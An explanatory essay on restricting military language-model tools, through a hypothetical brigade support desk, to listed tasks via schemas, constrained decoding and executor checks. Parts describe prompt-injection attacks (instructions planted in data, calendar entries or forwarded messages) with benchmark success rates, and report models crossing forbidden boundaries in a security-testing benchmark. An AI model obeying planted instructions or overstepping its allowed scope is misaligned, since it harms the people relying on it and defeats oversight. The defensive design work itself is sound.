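# Fixed task lists and structured formats as limits on military language-model tools

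## What does it mean to limit a language model to listed tasks?

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts well what comes next across a vast store of writing. The model processes text as tokens, which *How JSON Schema makes LLM output reliable* (JSON Schema, 2025) defines as strings of characters. According to *Structured outputs in vLLM* (2025), from the software company Red Hat, the model computes probabilities for the possible next tokens. The software around it then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The text that goes in at the start is the prompt. In a finished product, the prompt usually includes the developer's standing instructions as well as what the user typed.

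A language model on its own produces only text. It can act through a tool call, which is a structured instruction for other software to run a named function with given values. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, describes five steps. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of functions. The model replies with a tool call. The application runs the function, then sends the result back to the model, and the model writes an answer or makes another call. For instance, if a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model produces the function name `get_weather` and the value "Paris", and the application looks up the weather.

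A language model selects a tool, but the application executes it, a distinction that Aalto University's course page *Function Calling and Tool Schemas* includes in its learning objectives. The executor is the ordinary software that receives the model's call, checks it, and either carries it out or rejects it. Because every action passes through the executor, a developer can decide in advance which actions are possible. A military tool can therefore run on a very general model and still accept only a few types of request.

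An intent is the kind of task a user requests, such as medical evacuation or resupply. A field is one piece of information the task needs, such as a location or a priority. A task schema is a machine-readable form that lists the permitted intents, the fields for each intent and the values each field may take. In OpenAI's weather function, for example, the `units` field accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit", while `location` is a free-text field, which accepts any wording.

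The fourth term, allowlist, comes from computer security and means a list of what is permitted, with everything else blocked. The glossary entry for *application allowlisting* from NIST, the US standards agency, covers a list of programs that may be present or active on a computer. NIST also records a broader definition, a policy of "default deny all or allow by exception", which requires a clear and timely process for adding exceptions when the mission needs them.

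A short allowlist can still permit a very wide range of actions. OpenAI's guide includes a sample tool whose only input is Python code, which the application then executes. An allowlist with that single entry permits nearly anything a computer can do. The range of actions depends much more on what each entry can do and how tightly its fields are restricted than on the number of entries.

### A support desk with five tasks

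Imagine a brigade support desk, the office that soldiers in the field call when they need something. Its tool listens to a request, and a language model turns the request into one of five tasks. In short form, the schema looks like this, with every field compulsory:

```
medical_evacuation
    location      six-digit grid reference
    frequency     radio frequency at the pickup site
    patients      whole number
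    precedence    urgent | urgent_surgical | priority | routine | convenience

resupply
    item          water_litres | ration_cases | diesel_litres | radio_batteries
    quantity      whole number
    location      six-digit grid reference
    needed_by     day and time, six digits
    priority      urgent | priority | routine

vehicle_recovery
    vehicle       registration number
    location      six-digit grid reference
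    mobility      drives | rolls_under_tow | immobile
    crew          with_vehicle | left_vehicle
    enemy         none | expected | present

route_status
    route         one of the brigade's named routes
    vehicle_type  wheeled | tracked
    travel_time   day and time, six digits

weather
    location      six-digit grid reference
    start         day and time, six digits
    hours         6 | 12 | 24
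```

The desk is invented, but its forms are close to real ones. The U.S. Army's (2007) field manual *US Army Report and Message Formats* sets out fixed templates for medical evacuation, logistics resupply and maintenance support requests, route reports, weather forecasts and well over a hundred other messages. Its intended readers include "automation designers" as well as soldiers. The recovery fields follow the Army technical manual *TM 9-2350-275-BD*, which has the commander of a damaged vehicle report the vehicle, its location, whether it can move, its manning and enemy activity. The five grades of precedence come from the evacuation form reproduced in Army Study Guide's *Medical Evacuation Request*.

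Even shortening a form limits what callers can report. The Army's evacuation request lets a caller report patients of several grades in one message, separating the grades with the word BREAK. The desk's version takes only one grade, so a caller with one urgent and two routine patients has to make two requests or report all three as urgent.

The schema deliberately omits a field for who is asking. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in anything the application already knows. The desk's software knows which unit holds which radio, so it adds the unit's identity itself, and the model cannot get it wrong. The schema also does not yet include a no-match option, which would let the model report that no listed task fits.

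### Soft limits and hard limits

The easiest way to limit the model to these five tasks is to write into the prompt that the desk handles five kinds of request and declines the rest. The developer can also train the model to refuse everything else. Both are soft limits because they depend on the model's own computation, and they hold only when that computation produces the right result. A hard limit is enforced by software outside the model, so it holds regardless of what the model computes.

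Soft limits can block many off-task requests. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) turned general models into 21 single-purpose assistants with prompts listing allowed and forbidden behaviour, then asked them exam questions unrelated to their purpose. GPT-5 refused 98.4% of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 95.1%. Llama-3.3 (70B), a model that anyone can download, refused 69.7%. The team then disguised the same kind of question as a request within the assistant's purpose. Refusal rates for Gemini and Claude barely changed, but GPT-5's fell to 63.4% and Llama's to 4.2%.

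Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking is out of date. As with any such test, I think the more lasting lesson is about prediction. GPT-5 and Gemini performed almost alike on plain questions, but this did not predict their results when the wording changed, which differed by about 36 percentage points.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models under much harder pressure. In each of its 30 security-testing tasks, the goal lay behind a boundary that the instructions forbade the model to cross. Eight models stayed inside the boundary in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs. Ordinary work should produce fewer crossings, because there is usually a permitted route to the goal. Restating the boundary as a formal document with rules of engagement made no consistent difference, and the team concluded that formal wording "is not an enforcement mechanism". An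 army should therefore not expect well-written orders to enforce a model's limits.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for security in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. They argue that better prompts or training lower the risk but cannot guarantee protection, whereas controls in the surrounding system can. Their simplest design, the "action-selector" pattern, is nearly the same as the support desk. The model only translates a request into predefined tool calls, much as a switch statement in a program picks one branch from a fixed set. The results never go back to the model, so nothing in them can steer it. The support desk also keeps results from the model by stopping after the third of OpenAI's five steps.

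### Where a hard limit can sit

The earliest place to apply the limit is the form the user fills in. The soldier taps one of five buttons and completes the boxes, perhaps with the model turning speech into entries for each box. The model can't misroute the request (send it to the wrong listed task), because the soldier has chosen the task. But the soldier has to know the menu and stop to use it, and sparing people that effort was a large part of the reason for buying a language model.

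The limit can also apply while the model generates its output. At each step, constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema. In Red Hat's example, a program needs the single word "red", "blue" or "green", but an unconstrained model may reply with a sentence saying that it does not see colour and likes green. Constrained decoding lets the model output only one of the three words. OpenAI offers this kind of control for tool calls as "strict mode", and describes conformity to the schema without it as "best effort".

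The executor comes last. In OpenAI's sample code, a call to a function that the application does not recognise raises an error, and nothing runs. Bhattarai and Vu (2026) develop this approach in more detail in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*. In their design, the model proposes an action from a finite list, and ordinary software decides whether to allow it, taking into account who is asking and in what setting. A trusted adapter then turns the approved proposal into a real command. If the deciding software is correct and every action has to pass through it, no model output can trigger an unlisted or forbidden action.

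The guarantee fails if the checker has a bug or if somebody left a second route to the supply system open during testing. Bhattarai and Vu promise only control over authorization, not good behaviour by the model. Someone with permission to send email can still send a harmful message. Similarly, the support desk has no function for calling in artillery, so it cannot do that, but it can still send an ambulance to the wrong place.

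A developer can use all of these controls together and write the list only once. According to JSON Schema, the same schema can steer the generation of an output or check a finished one. Checking a finished output and rejecting it if it does not conform is called validation. A designer who could keep only one of the three controls should keep the executor's, because the executor is the only thing between a tool call and the supply system. The other two reduce the number of bad calls that reach the executor.

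### One request, from speech to order

A sergeant calls the desk: "We need forty cases of rations at grid four five one, eight eight seven, by eighteen hundred today. Nothing urgent." Speech-recognition software turns this into text. The desk's application builds a prompt from its standing instructions, the five task forms, the date (the fifth of the month) and the sergeant's words. The model then generates this, token by token:

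```
{
  "intent": "resupply",
  "item": "ration_cases",
  "quantity": 40,
  "location": "451887",
  "needed_by": "051800",
  "priority": "routine"
}
```

The executor finds "resupply" on its list and all five fields filled in. It checks that 40 is a whole number, that "ration_cases" is one of the four items, and that the location has six digits. It adds the sergeant's unit, confirms that the unit may draw rations, places the order and sends a confirmation in fixed wording. The model did a small but useful part of the work by recognising a resupply request that didn't contain the word "resupply", taking "nothing urgent" to mean routine, and turning "eighteen hundred today" into a day and time.

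Now suppose that the speech software heard "fourteen". The number 14 is a valid whole number, so the tool call still passes every check. The output has format validity, meaning that it conforms to the schema, but it lacks content accuracy, which requires the chosen intent and field values to be what the requester meant. In a JSON Schema article, a company that builds constrained decoding notes that developers must still test whether the model extracted the right information, even when the format is guaranteed. The best chance of catching the error at the desk is for the sergeant to notice it on hearing the confirmation.

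### The sixth request

An hour later the same sergeant finds an unexploded shell beside the ration point. The request is legitimate and more urgent than the rations. The U.S. Army manual has a format for requesting explosive ordnance disposal support, and others for decontamination and road clearance, but the desk has no format for this request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this drawback in their own designs, where the tool mistakenly blocks harmless requests that developers did not foresee. In their example of a file assistant, a fixed set of commands provides security but removes most of the flexible searching that made a language model attractive. A model that has to answer with one of five tasks might also report the shell as a vehicle recovery, which may be worse than refusing the request.

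The brigade could add more tasks to its list of five. But OpenAI recommends keeping the number of functions available at the start of a turn small to improve accuracy, and loosely suggests fewer than 20. The Army's manual has several times that many formats, so someone has to decide which needs the desk will serve and provide another way to meet the rest.

When the brigade limits its tool to these five tasks, an officer can see much of the benefit by reading the schema for a few minutes, since it shows every kind of action the tool can take. The brigade loses out when a soldier needs a sixth task, and how much it loses depends on coverage, the share of real requests that some listed task can express in full. To measure coverage, the officer would have to go through the desk's radio logs.

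## How is the limit enforced?

Software can apply the support desk's schema while the model is generating a tool call, and again when the executor receives it. Constrained decoding applies the schema during generation by changing the probabilities from which the software picks each token. A model's vocabulary, the full set of tokens it can produce, has about 128,000 entries for Llama 3 and 262,000 for Gemma 3, according to *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026). At most points in the resupply form, only a few of these tokens can come next, and constrained decoding has to block the rest.

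### Masking the next token

The software that does the blocking is usually called an engine. It starts by compiling the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states, each standing for a position in the form, with rules for which characters lead from one state to another. The desk's engine does this once, because the schema stays the same. It then repeats a short routine for every token:

1. The engine follows the text so far to its current state.
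2. It finds every token that could come next and still leave some way to complete the form. The record of which tokens are allowed is the mask.
3. The model computes its probabilities as usual.
4. The engine sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. The software picks one of the remaining tokens.

The loop stops when the form is complete and the engine allows only the token that ends the output. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, the new probability is:

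```
p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)    if t is allowed
p'(t) = 0                                            otherwise
```

Suppose only two tokens are allowed, "MED" for medical evacuation and "RES" for resupply. The model gives "MED" a probability of 0.50, "RES" 0.20 and all the disallowed tokens together 0.30. Enforcing the limit sets the disallowed tokens to 0 and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.70, so "MED" rises to about 0.71 and "RES" to about 0.29.

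"MED" is still two and a half times as likely as "RES" after masking, so the mask adds no information about which task the sergeant meant. It also discards the 0.30 probability on other tokens, which may have come from a harmless opening such as "Sure, here is the form" or indicated that the request fitted neither task. Without a no-match option in the schema, the output looks the same in both cases.

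Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constrained Decoding* how masking affects the probability of a complete answer. At each step, masking divides the chosen token's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens (0.70 in the example), so the probability of a valid answer is divided by the product of these totals. No total can exceed 1, so masking never makes the right answer less likely, as long as the schema permits that answer and the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same. If the schema doesn't permit the right answer, its probability is zero.

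### From a form to an automaton

Older engines tested the whole vocabulary at every step. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, described how to do most of that work in advance and built the method into an engine called Outlines. It starts from a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. The pattern for the desk's grid reference is `[0-9]{6}`, meaning six digits. Outlines turns the pattern into an automaton and works out which tokens the automaton would accept in each state. During generation, Outlines only has to look up the current state in a table.

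The automaton for a six-digit grid reference needs seven states, one for each possible count of digits read so far, from zero to six. If the model produces "451" as a single token, the automaton moves from zero digits to three. The tokens "8", "88" and "887" can all follow. After five digits, "18" would bring the total to seven, so the engine blocks it.

A pattern controls only the form of an answer. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2, a small early model, when Noam Chomsky was born. Without a pattern, the model wrote that he was born in about 1895, near Paris. With a pattern that allowed only years beginning with 19, it answered 1952, but the correct year is 1928.

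Regular expressions are enough for a flat form because the form has a limited number of positions, and an automaton can have a state for each. They are not enough for an order whose tasks can contain smaller tasks, to any depth. The engine has to ensure that every bracket the model opens is closed, and an automaton with a fixed number of states can track only a limited number of open brackets. This kind of order needs a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. The matching machine is a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to the states. It puts a marker on the stack for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket.

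JSON, the format of the desk's tool calls, allows unlimited nesting. However, *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) points out that a regular expression can describe JSON that fits a particular schema, because the schema limits the nesting. The desk could therefore put a list of patients inside its evacuation form without needing a context-free grammar. It would need one only if a form could contain a copy of itself.

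A rule that no two entries in a list may be the same is harder still to enforce. According to JSON Schema, such a rule goes beyond context-free grammars because the engine has to remember every earlier entry. Rules that make one field depend on another can cause similar problems. Most products support only part of the schema language or leave such rules to a check after generation. A schema that is easy to read may therefore contain rules that an engine can't enforce.

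### Tokens that cross a boundary

Grammars divide text into symbols such as a name, a colon or a bracket, but tokens often don't line up with these symbols. In Willard and Louf's example, the Python line `def foo(): pass` contains the token `oo(`, which finishes the function's name and opens the bracket after it. The engine has to check both parts, because one that considers only one grammar symbol at a time would block the token even though the resulting text would be valid.

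The model can still write the same text with smaller tokens, but it may give them a low probability, and the unusual split affects what it generates next. Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) measured this effect in *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* by having the model Mistral 7B answer school mathematics problems in JSON. It got 41.5% right without constraints, 30.8% with crude masking and 41.8% with masking that handled these tokens properly. Much of the harm blamed on required formats may therefore come from crude masking.

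Other engines are too permissive instead. Li, Dong and colleagues report that one called Syncode saves time by checking only the first two grammar symbols in each token, which lets some invalid tokens through.

### What masking costs

An engine spends time compiling the schema and then computing a mask for each token. The table's compile times for Outlines, XGrammar and llguidance are medians from *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which tested engines on real schemas. The mask times for XGrammar and llguidance, and both figures for PSC, a newer method, come from Li and colleagues, who developed PSC. The XGrammar-2 figures come from its developers, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*.

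| Engine | Compiling one schema | Computing one mask |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 3.5 to 8 seconds | no separate figure |
| XGrammar | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds | 26 milliseconds |
| llguidance | 0.01 seconds or less | 0.07 milliseconds |
| XGrammar-2 | 0.005 seconds | 0.13 milliseconds |
| PSC | 28 seconds | 0.002 milliseconds |

The figures come from different schemas and machines, so only the large differences mean much, and even some of those depend on the test. In the XGrammar-2 team's tool-calling test, the original XGrammar computed masks quickly but took more than a second to compile the sets of functions, while llguidance took more than a millisecond per token with one output format. Each team was also comparing its own engine with its rivals'.

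The compile time hardly matters for the support desk, because its schema is fixed and the engine can compile it when the system starts. Even PSC's half-minute would be acceptable. Computing the masks for a 60-token tool call would take about 4 milliseconds at llguidance's speed in the table and about a second and a half at XGrammar's.

Engines can also compute the mask while the model is computing its probabilities, which avoids much of the delay. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of constrained JSON on a recent version of vLLM, a program for running language models. With eight requests running at once, constraints slowed Llama-3.1-8B from 1,121 to 1,063 tokens per second and Qwen3-8B from 1,155 to 908. The researchers had predicted that constraints would at least halve the speed. Constraints can even save time where the form leaves only one possible continuation, such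 as the name of the next field, because an engine can insert the text without running the model for each token. Geng and colleagues found that the Guidance library, which uses this shortcut, took 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the same model without constraints.

Complex grammars are still slow to enforce. In Li and colleagues' tests, llguidance took almost 20 times as long to compute a mask for Java as for a JSON schema. A short list of simple forms is therefore about the fastest thing an engine can enforce, so speed is a weak reason for an army to leave out constrained decoding.

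Access to the model can be a bigger obstacle, because an engine has to run alongside the model to change its probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that its method could not work with services such as OpenAI's, which did not expose the full set of probabilities. OpenAI has since added its own strict mode. To choose and inspect the engine, an army has to run the model on its own machines, because renting a model means relying on the vendor's engine.

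### How masking can distort a choice

A mask blocks tokens that cannot lead to a valid output, but it does not account for how likely the remaining tokens are to lead to one. This can badly distort the choice between two valid outputs.

Suppose the first token can be A or B. The model gives A a probability of 0.9, but after A it has only a 0.01 chance of continuing in a valid way. It gives B a probability of 0.1, and everything it would write after B is valid. The mask allows both tokens because both can lead to a valid output, so the software picks A 90% of the time. After A, it must block continuations that make up 99% of the model's probability and choose from the remaining 1%.

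If the model instead writes 1,000 outputs freely and only the valid ones are kept, the result is different. About 900 start with A, and 9 of those are valid. The other 100 start with B, and all are valid. So only 9 of the 109 valid outputs, or about 8%, start with A. Mathematicians call this conditioning on validity, and it better shows which valid output the model is more likely to write. By this measure, masking picks A about eleven times too often.

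This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, since the mask leaves B's probability at 10%. But it raises the combined probability of the valid outputs that start with A from 0.9% to 90%, when most of the probability should have gone to B.

*AdapTrack* (Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the same thing in program code. A model had to complete a call to a function that computes the rank of a matrix. It gave the highest probability, 57.44%, to `matrix_rank`, which no longer existed in that version of the software. The correct replacement, `linalg.matrix_rank`, had 19.21%, and `matrix_power`, which does something quite different, had only 0.20%. With masking, `matrix_power` rose to 57.70%. The engine had allowed the token `matrix` because some valid names begin with it. By the time it blocked `rank`, the model could not go back and start with `linalg`.

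The same problem could occur at the support desk. Suppose the sergeant reports that the unexploded shell is blocking a supply route, and the model would otherwise output the label "route_clearance", which is not on the list. The engine allows "route" because "route_status" is on the list. After "route_", the only permitted continuation is "status", so the desk looks up the state of the road. The output does not show that the model would have produced a different label.

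The mask distorts the model's output little when the model would almost always have produced valid output without it. A well-prompted model should come close to this when handling an ordinary ration request. The risk of distortion grows when a request fits the forms badly, which is also when a wrong choice is hardest to spot.

### Grammar-aligned decoding

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, set out to correct this distortion. They first demonstrated it with a deliberately awkward grammar that accepts only 00000 or a 1 followed by any four binary digits. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model Mixtral produced one about 90% of the time without constraints but only 30% of the time with masking, because the engine forced any string that started with 0 to finish as 00000.

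The correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from that token without constraints. In the earlier example, A gets 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B gets 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. After rescaling, A has about 8% and B about 92%, which are the model's own probabilities for each token given that the output is valid.

Calculating that chance exactly is difficult because it would mean adding up every possible continuation. Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, approximates it by generating repeatedly. The first attempt works like ordinary masking. The algorithm records how much probability led to dead ends and gives those beginnings less weight on later attempts. With enough attempts, the results approach the correct distribution.

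A soldier on the radio can't wait for that many attempts. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, found that ASAp took an average of 16.6 seconds per output on a set of small grammars, against 3 seconds for masking. With a full grammar for SQL, a database query language, ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce one output. Their method, SHIM, trains a small correction in advance from 1,000 unconstrained outputs of the model. On the small grammars, SHIM came four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking, at about the same speed. Results on database queries were mixed, and plain masking was still the best on one of the four tests.

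Another method, AdapTrack, lets the software go back and replace an earlier token when the model puts most of its probability on invalid continuations after it. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the model with the mask in place, rewarding good complete outputs.

The desk can avoid most of this processing for its most important field, the intent. There are only five intents, so the software can compute the model's probability for each complete name and rescale the five results to add up to one. This gives the exact probability of each intent, given that the answer must be one of the five, and "route_status" isn't favored for sharing its first word with "route_clearance". Scoring every value would take too long for fields with a million possible values, such as grid references, but the model is less likely to produce something other than six digits there.

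### Checking afterwards and trying again

A developer can also use rejection sampling, which means letting the model write freely, checking the finished output and asking again if it fails. Park and colleagues note that this gives exactly the right distribution, because it keeps valid outputs in the proportions in which the model produces them. In the example with A and B, retrying would pick B about 92% of the time.

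The drawback is that this can take many attempts. Only 10.9% of outputs in that example are valid, so the software would need about nine attempts on average. A model that usually follows the format needs far fewer. JSON Schema's article uses an illustrative figure of 95% valid outputs, which gives an average of 1.05 attempts. If each attempt were independent, three failures in a row would happen once in 8,000 requests.

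Retries after an invalid output often aren't independent. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt should produce the same invalid output every time. Adding an error message to the prompt can break the loop, but it also changes the prompt, so the valid outputs may no longer follow the same distribution as those for the original. A badly formed request may also fail on every attempt, so the software needs a maximum number of tries and a person to take over when it reaches that limit.

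Validation has one practical advantage over masking. The operator can see from repeated failures that something is wrong, whereas a masked model produces a tidy form either way. Developers who use masking can recover some of this warning by having the engine record how much probability it removes at each step. In the first example, it removed 0.30. A high figure at the start of the intent field could justify asking the caller to repeat the request, though the desk would have to test what threshold to use.

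For a short form and a capable model, either method will almost always produce valid outputs. Masking is the better choice for the desk because its delay is predictable. The desk should still validate the result.

### The executor's own checks

Once the executor has found the function name on its own allowlist, it runs the checks for that function. For resupply, they might be:

```
resupply
    type         quantity is a whole number
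                 location and needed_by have six digits
    range        quantity is between 1 and 500
                 location is inside the brigade's area
                 needed_by is a real time within the next 72 hours
    permission   this unit may draw this item
                 the order is within the unit's allowance
```

The type checks mostly repeat what the mask has already done. The range checks catch errors that the mask allows. "322561" has six digits, so it fits the desk's pattern for a day and time, but it means day 32, at 25 hours and 61 minutes. A more careful pattern could exclude it, but no fixed pattern could exclude "051800" for being in the past, because that depends on when the call arrives. Permission depends on records outside the text, such as which unit holds the radio and how much that unit has drawn this week.

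A developer can run some permission checks earlier by giving the engine a different schema for each caller. The XGrammar-2 paper describes this as common in systems with many functions, where each request may come with its own set. A unit that may not order diesel would then get a schema without a diesel option. The executor still has to check permissions, in case the application attached the wrong schema.

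Engines also make mistakes. Geng and colleagues measure an engine's reliability by comparing the schemas it accepts with those its outputs actually conform to. The commercial services they tested supported fewer schemas but were very reliable on those they accepted. According to an older vLLM guide to structured decoding, one engine failed to enforce the format in some tests with long inputs. At the time, vLLM's version of XGrammar could not enforce numeric ranges in JSON. Newer versions may have fixed these faults, but an army would need to test the exact version it installs.

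Even a perfect engine guarantees only that a *completed* output will be valid. If the model reaches its length limit halfway through the form, the executor receives a fragment. A call may also bypass the engine, perhaps because it comes from an old test script or a backup model installed without constraints. The executor therefore has to treat every call as unchecked.

Using one schema for both controls keeps them consistent, but any error in the schema then affects both. If the schema is missing an upper limit on rations, both the engine and the executor's format check will allow an order for 40,000 cases. The unit's allowance, which comes from the supply system, could still stop the order. At least some of the executor's limits should therefore come from a source other than the schema.

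### The gap that a free-text field opens

The resupply form has no field for a note such as "leave them behind the church, the bridge is out". The obvious solution is to add a free-text field called `remarks`. The engine can still enforce the quotation marks around the remark and limit its length, but it has almost no control over the meaning.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) provides a measure of how much freedom this adds, called "free bits". It is the sum, over all steps, of the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens that the mask allows. Text that the schema fixes completely scores zero. A choice between the desk's five intents scores about 2.3 if each is a single token. With one token per digit and a three-digit quantity, the whole resupply form scores about 56. A free token from Llama 3's vocabulary scores almost 17, so a 20-token remark scores about 340, six times as much as the rest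 of the form.

What text in the remarks field can do depends on who or what reads it. If the model writes "also send two ambulances to the same place" and a supply clerk acts on it, an unchecked evacuation request has passed through the resupply form. A second language model that summarises the day's orders might treat an instruction in the remarks as addressed to it, which is prompt injection. If a program runs the field as code or as a database query, the limit on functions is largely gone.

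An order can also pass every check and still contain an error. The model may put "needed before the noon attack" in the remarks but leave `priority` as routine, so the software that sorts orders by priority puts this one at the bottom.

Free text can also surround a tool call. XGrammar-2 includes a mode that lets the model write ordinary prose and enforces a format only after the model produces a specific marker. This suits a chatbot that sometimes calls functions, but on the support desk it would let the model tell a sergeant that an ambulance was on its way without calling the evacuation function. The desk should therefore constrain the whole output and send confirmations in fixed wording.

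Further lists, such as a choice of delivery points, can replace much of the remarks field. For the remaining details, the executor can attach the sergeant's own words from the speech transcript, marked for a human reader, and keep them away from any software that acts on text. The clerk still learns about the bridge, and the model has no free-text field to write in.

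## What can an operator or tester predict once the list is closed?

Without a remarks field, every resupply order the desk can place is a combination of a few listed or limited values. The argument for closed lists builds on this in three steps:

1. People can count everything the tool could do.
2. They can review and test whatever they can count.
3. After that review, operators know what to expect from the tool.

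Each step holds for some tools with a closed list and fails for others.

### Counting the orders

Suppose the brigade now sends supplies only in standard loads, and callers no longer give a quantity or a time on the resupply form. The three remaining fields cover 12 classes of item, 4 priorities and 50 named delivery points, which makes 12 × 4 × 50 = 2,400 possible commands. An officer who spent ten seconds on each could read them all in under seven hours and cross out any that should never be sent, such as diesel for a delivery point inside a field hospital.

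The desk's original form was much looser. Even if the brigade's area measures only 20 kilometres by 20, the executor's checks allow 4 items, 500 quantities, 40,000 grid squares, 4,320 possible minutes in the next 72 hours and 3 priorities, which makes about a trillion possible orders. A reviewer can't read them all but can still cover them with rules. If the executor treats every quantity from 1 to 500 in the same way, a tester can try 0, 1, 500 and 501 and be fairly confident about the other quantities.

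A free-text field allows far too many entries to list. With Llama 3's vocabulary, a 20-token remark can take roughly 10^102 forms. That set is finite, and a reviewer could still check it if rules covered the remarks, but none do. "Leave them by the church" and "don't leave them by the church" look almost the same and mean opposite things, so a tester can't pick a few remarks to stand for all the others. A closed list helps a reviewer only if its entries are few enough to read or regular enough to cover with rules.

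### Testing orders in sequence

Three resupply commands can form 2,400 × 2,400 × 2,400 sequences, or about 14 billion. A program that tested a thousand sequences a second would need 160 days to test them all, and about 1,050 years if each sequence had a fourth command.

Testers can't ignore sequences, because the effect of a supply order can depend on the orders before it. Three loads of diesel may each be reasonable but together empty the depot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example from computing, in which an assistant is limited to two commands, one that finds files and one that moves them. Both seem harmless, but an attacker who can steer the assistant could use them together to put sensitive files on a public network drive.

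The executor can prevent some of these harms by keeping a running total. If it refuses any order that would take the depot below its reserve, no sequence of orders can empty the depot, and testers only have to check that the refusal works. Each harm that testers want to rule out needs a similar rule. There is no rule against a harm nobody has thought of, and the sequence that causes it may be among the 14 billion that nobody ran.

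### What the tool could do and what it will do

These tests concern the executor, which receives commands from the model. The model takes speech as input, and nobody can list everything a sergeant might say. An officer who has read all 2,400 commands knows everything the resupply form could produce, but she doesn't know which command the model will output when a sergeant says "we're nearly dry up here", which could mean water or diesel.

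Testers can check only a sample of requests here. If they draw 300 at random from real radio traffic and the model gets all of them right, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on such requests is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 requests without an error. Even then, the result applies only to that model and to callers who talk in much the same way.

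A closed list therefore makes it much easier to predict what the desk will not do than how it will handle a particular request. As long as the executor works, the desk will not call in artillery, whichever model the brigade installs. A prediction that a particular request will bring water is only as reliable as the model.

Most soldiers will never read the schema, so they'll form their expectations by using the desk. If it gets one request in a hundred wrong, at random, about 13% of soldiers will have had no errors after 200 requests each. Those soldiers could easily stop listening to the confirmation and miss the next error. Training would have to cover how often the desk makes mistakes as well as what it cannot do.

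A command's effect can also change while its name stays the same. Sending water to point 12 may be safe when the officer reads the list and dangerous a week later, when the enemy can see the road. A software update might make the same resupply function send a drone instead of a truck. The officer's approval applies only to the conditions she had in mind and the version she read.

### Hostile text in the inputs

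A random sample of requests also reveals little about an enemy who chooses the words. Prompt injection is the main form of this attack on language-model tools. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must prevent that text from triggering any consequential action. Their action-selector design, which the desk also uses, does this by keeping outside data away from the model, so a sentence an enemy plants in a supply database or a weather report cannot influence the model's choice.

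This protection doesn't extend to the request itself. An enemy with a captured radio can speak to the desk directly. If the brigade let the desk read forwarded messages from, say, a haulage contractor, an attacker could also hide an instruction in one of them to send diesel to point 37. The attacker still can't trigger an action outside the list, but might be able to trigger any of the 2,400 resupply commands or the desk's other four tasks.

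The same problem arises in the paper's example of a furniture retailer's customer-service chatbot. A malicious prompt could still match the wrong entry on the chatbot's allowlist, but the researchers assume that every entry is safe to execute. That seems reasonable for a shop, where the worst result may be a cancelled sofa order. A brigade can't assume this, because sending a load of diesel to a crossroads under enemy observation could get the drivers killed. For each command on the list, the reviewing officer should ask what would happen if the enemy had chosen it.

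Attackers can also change the values inside a permitted action. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it looks at any data, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to that address. Text planted in a calendar entry can't add a second email, but it can change the body of the first. Attackers can do much less when a field accepts only a few values. If a model may answer only yes or no when asked whether a file is an invoice, a hostile file can at worst be mistaken for an invoice.

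*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, found that hidden instructions succeeded more often when users left more decisions to the model. On banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when requests were most open and 13.9% when they were fully specified. A sergeant who names the item, the priority and the delivery point probably leaves fewer decisions for an attacker to influence.

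### Protection and lost work in tests

Researchers have tested tool allowlists on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in the data. These tests use a new list for each task, unlike the desk's fixed list. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, used a language model to plan each task. Before anything read the data, the model read the user's request and the tool catalogue and wrote a plan of what the task needed. Ordinary code then checked each tool call against the plan.

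In one task, the user asks for the names and email addresses of the other people invited to a networking event. The plan allows only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email the attacker, which the undefended assistant followed. With the plan in place, the code blocks the email and allows both lookups.

*NOMOS* (2026) compares two other controls on AgentDojo tasks: the benchmark's built-in tool filter, which selects the available tools once per task, and a gate that checks every call against a written policy. The table shows the protection each control provides and its drawbacks.

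| Test | Control | Attacks that succeeded | Effect on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | None | 45.7% | None |
| Shavit | Plan limits tools, values and order of steps | 3.3% | Flags a call in 40% of tasks |
| Shavit | Plan limits tools and values, lookups exempt | 4.3% | Flags a call in 27.6% of tasks |
| Shavit | Built-in tool filter | 6.5% | No loss |
| *NOMOS* | Built-in tool filter | 11.8% | Completion falls from 79.2% to 58.3% |
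| *NOMOS* | Policy gate on every call | 0% | Completion falls by 8.3 points |

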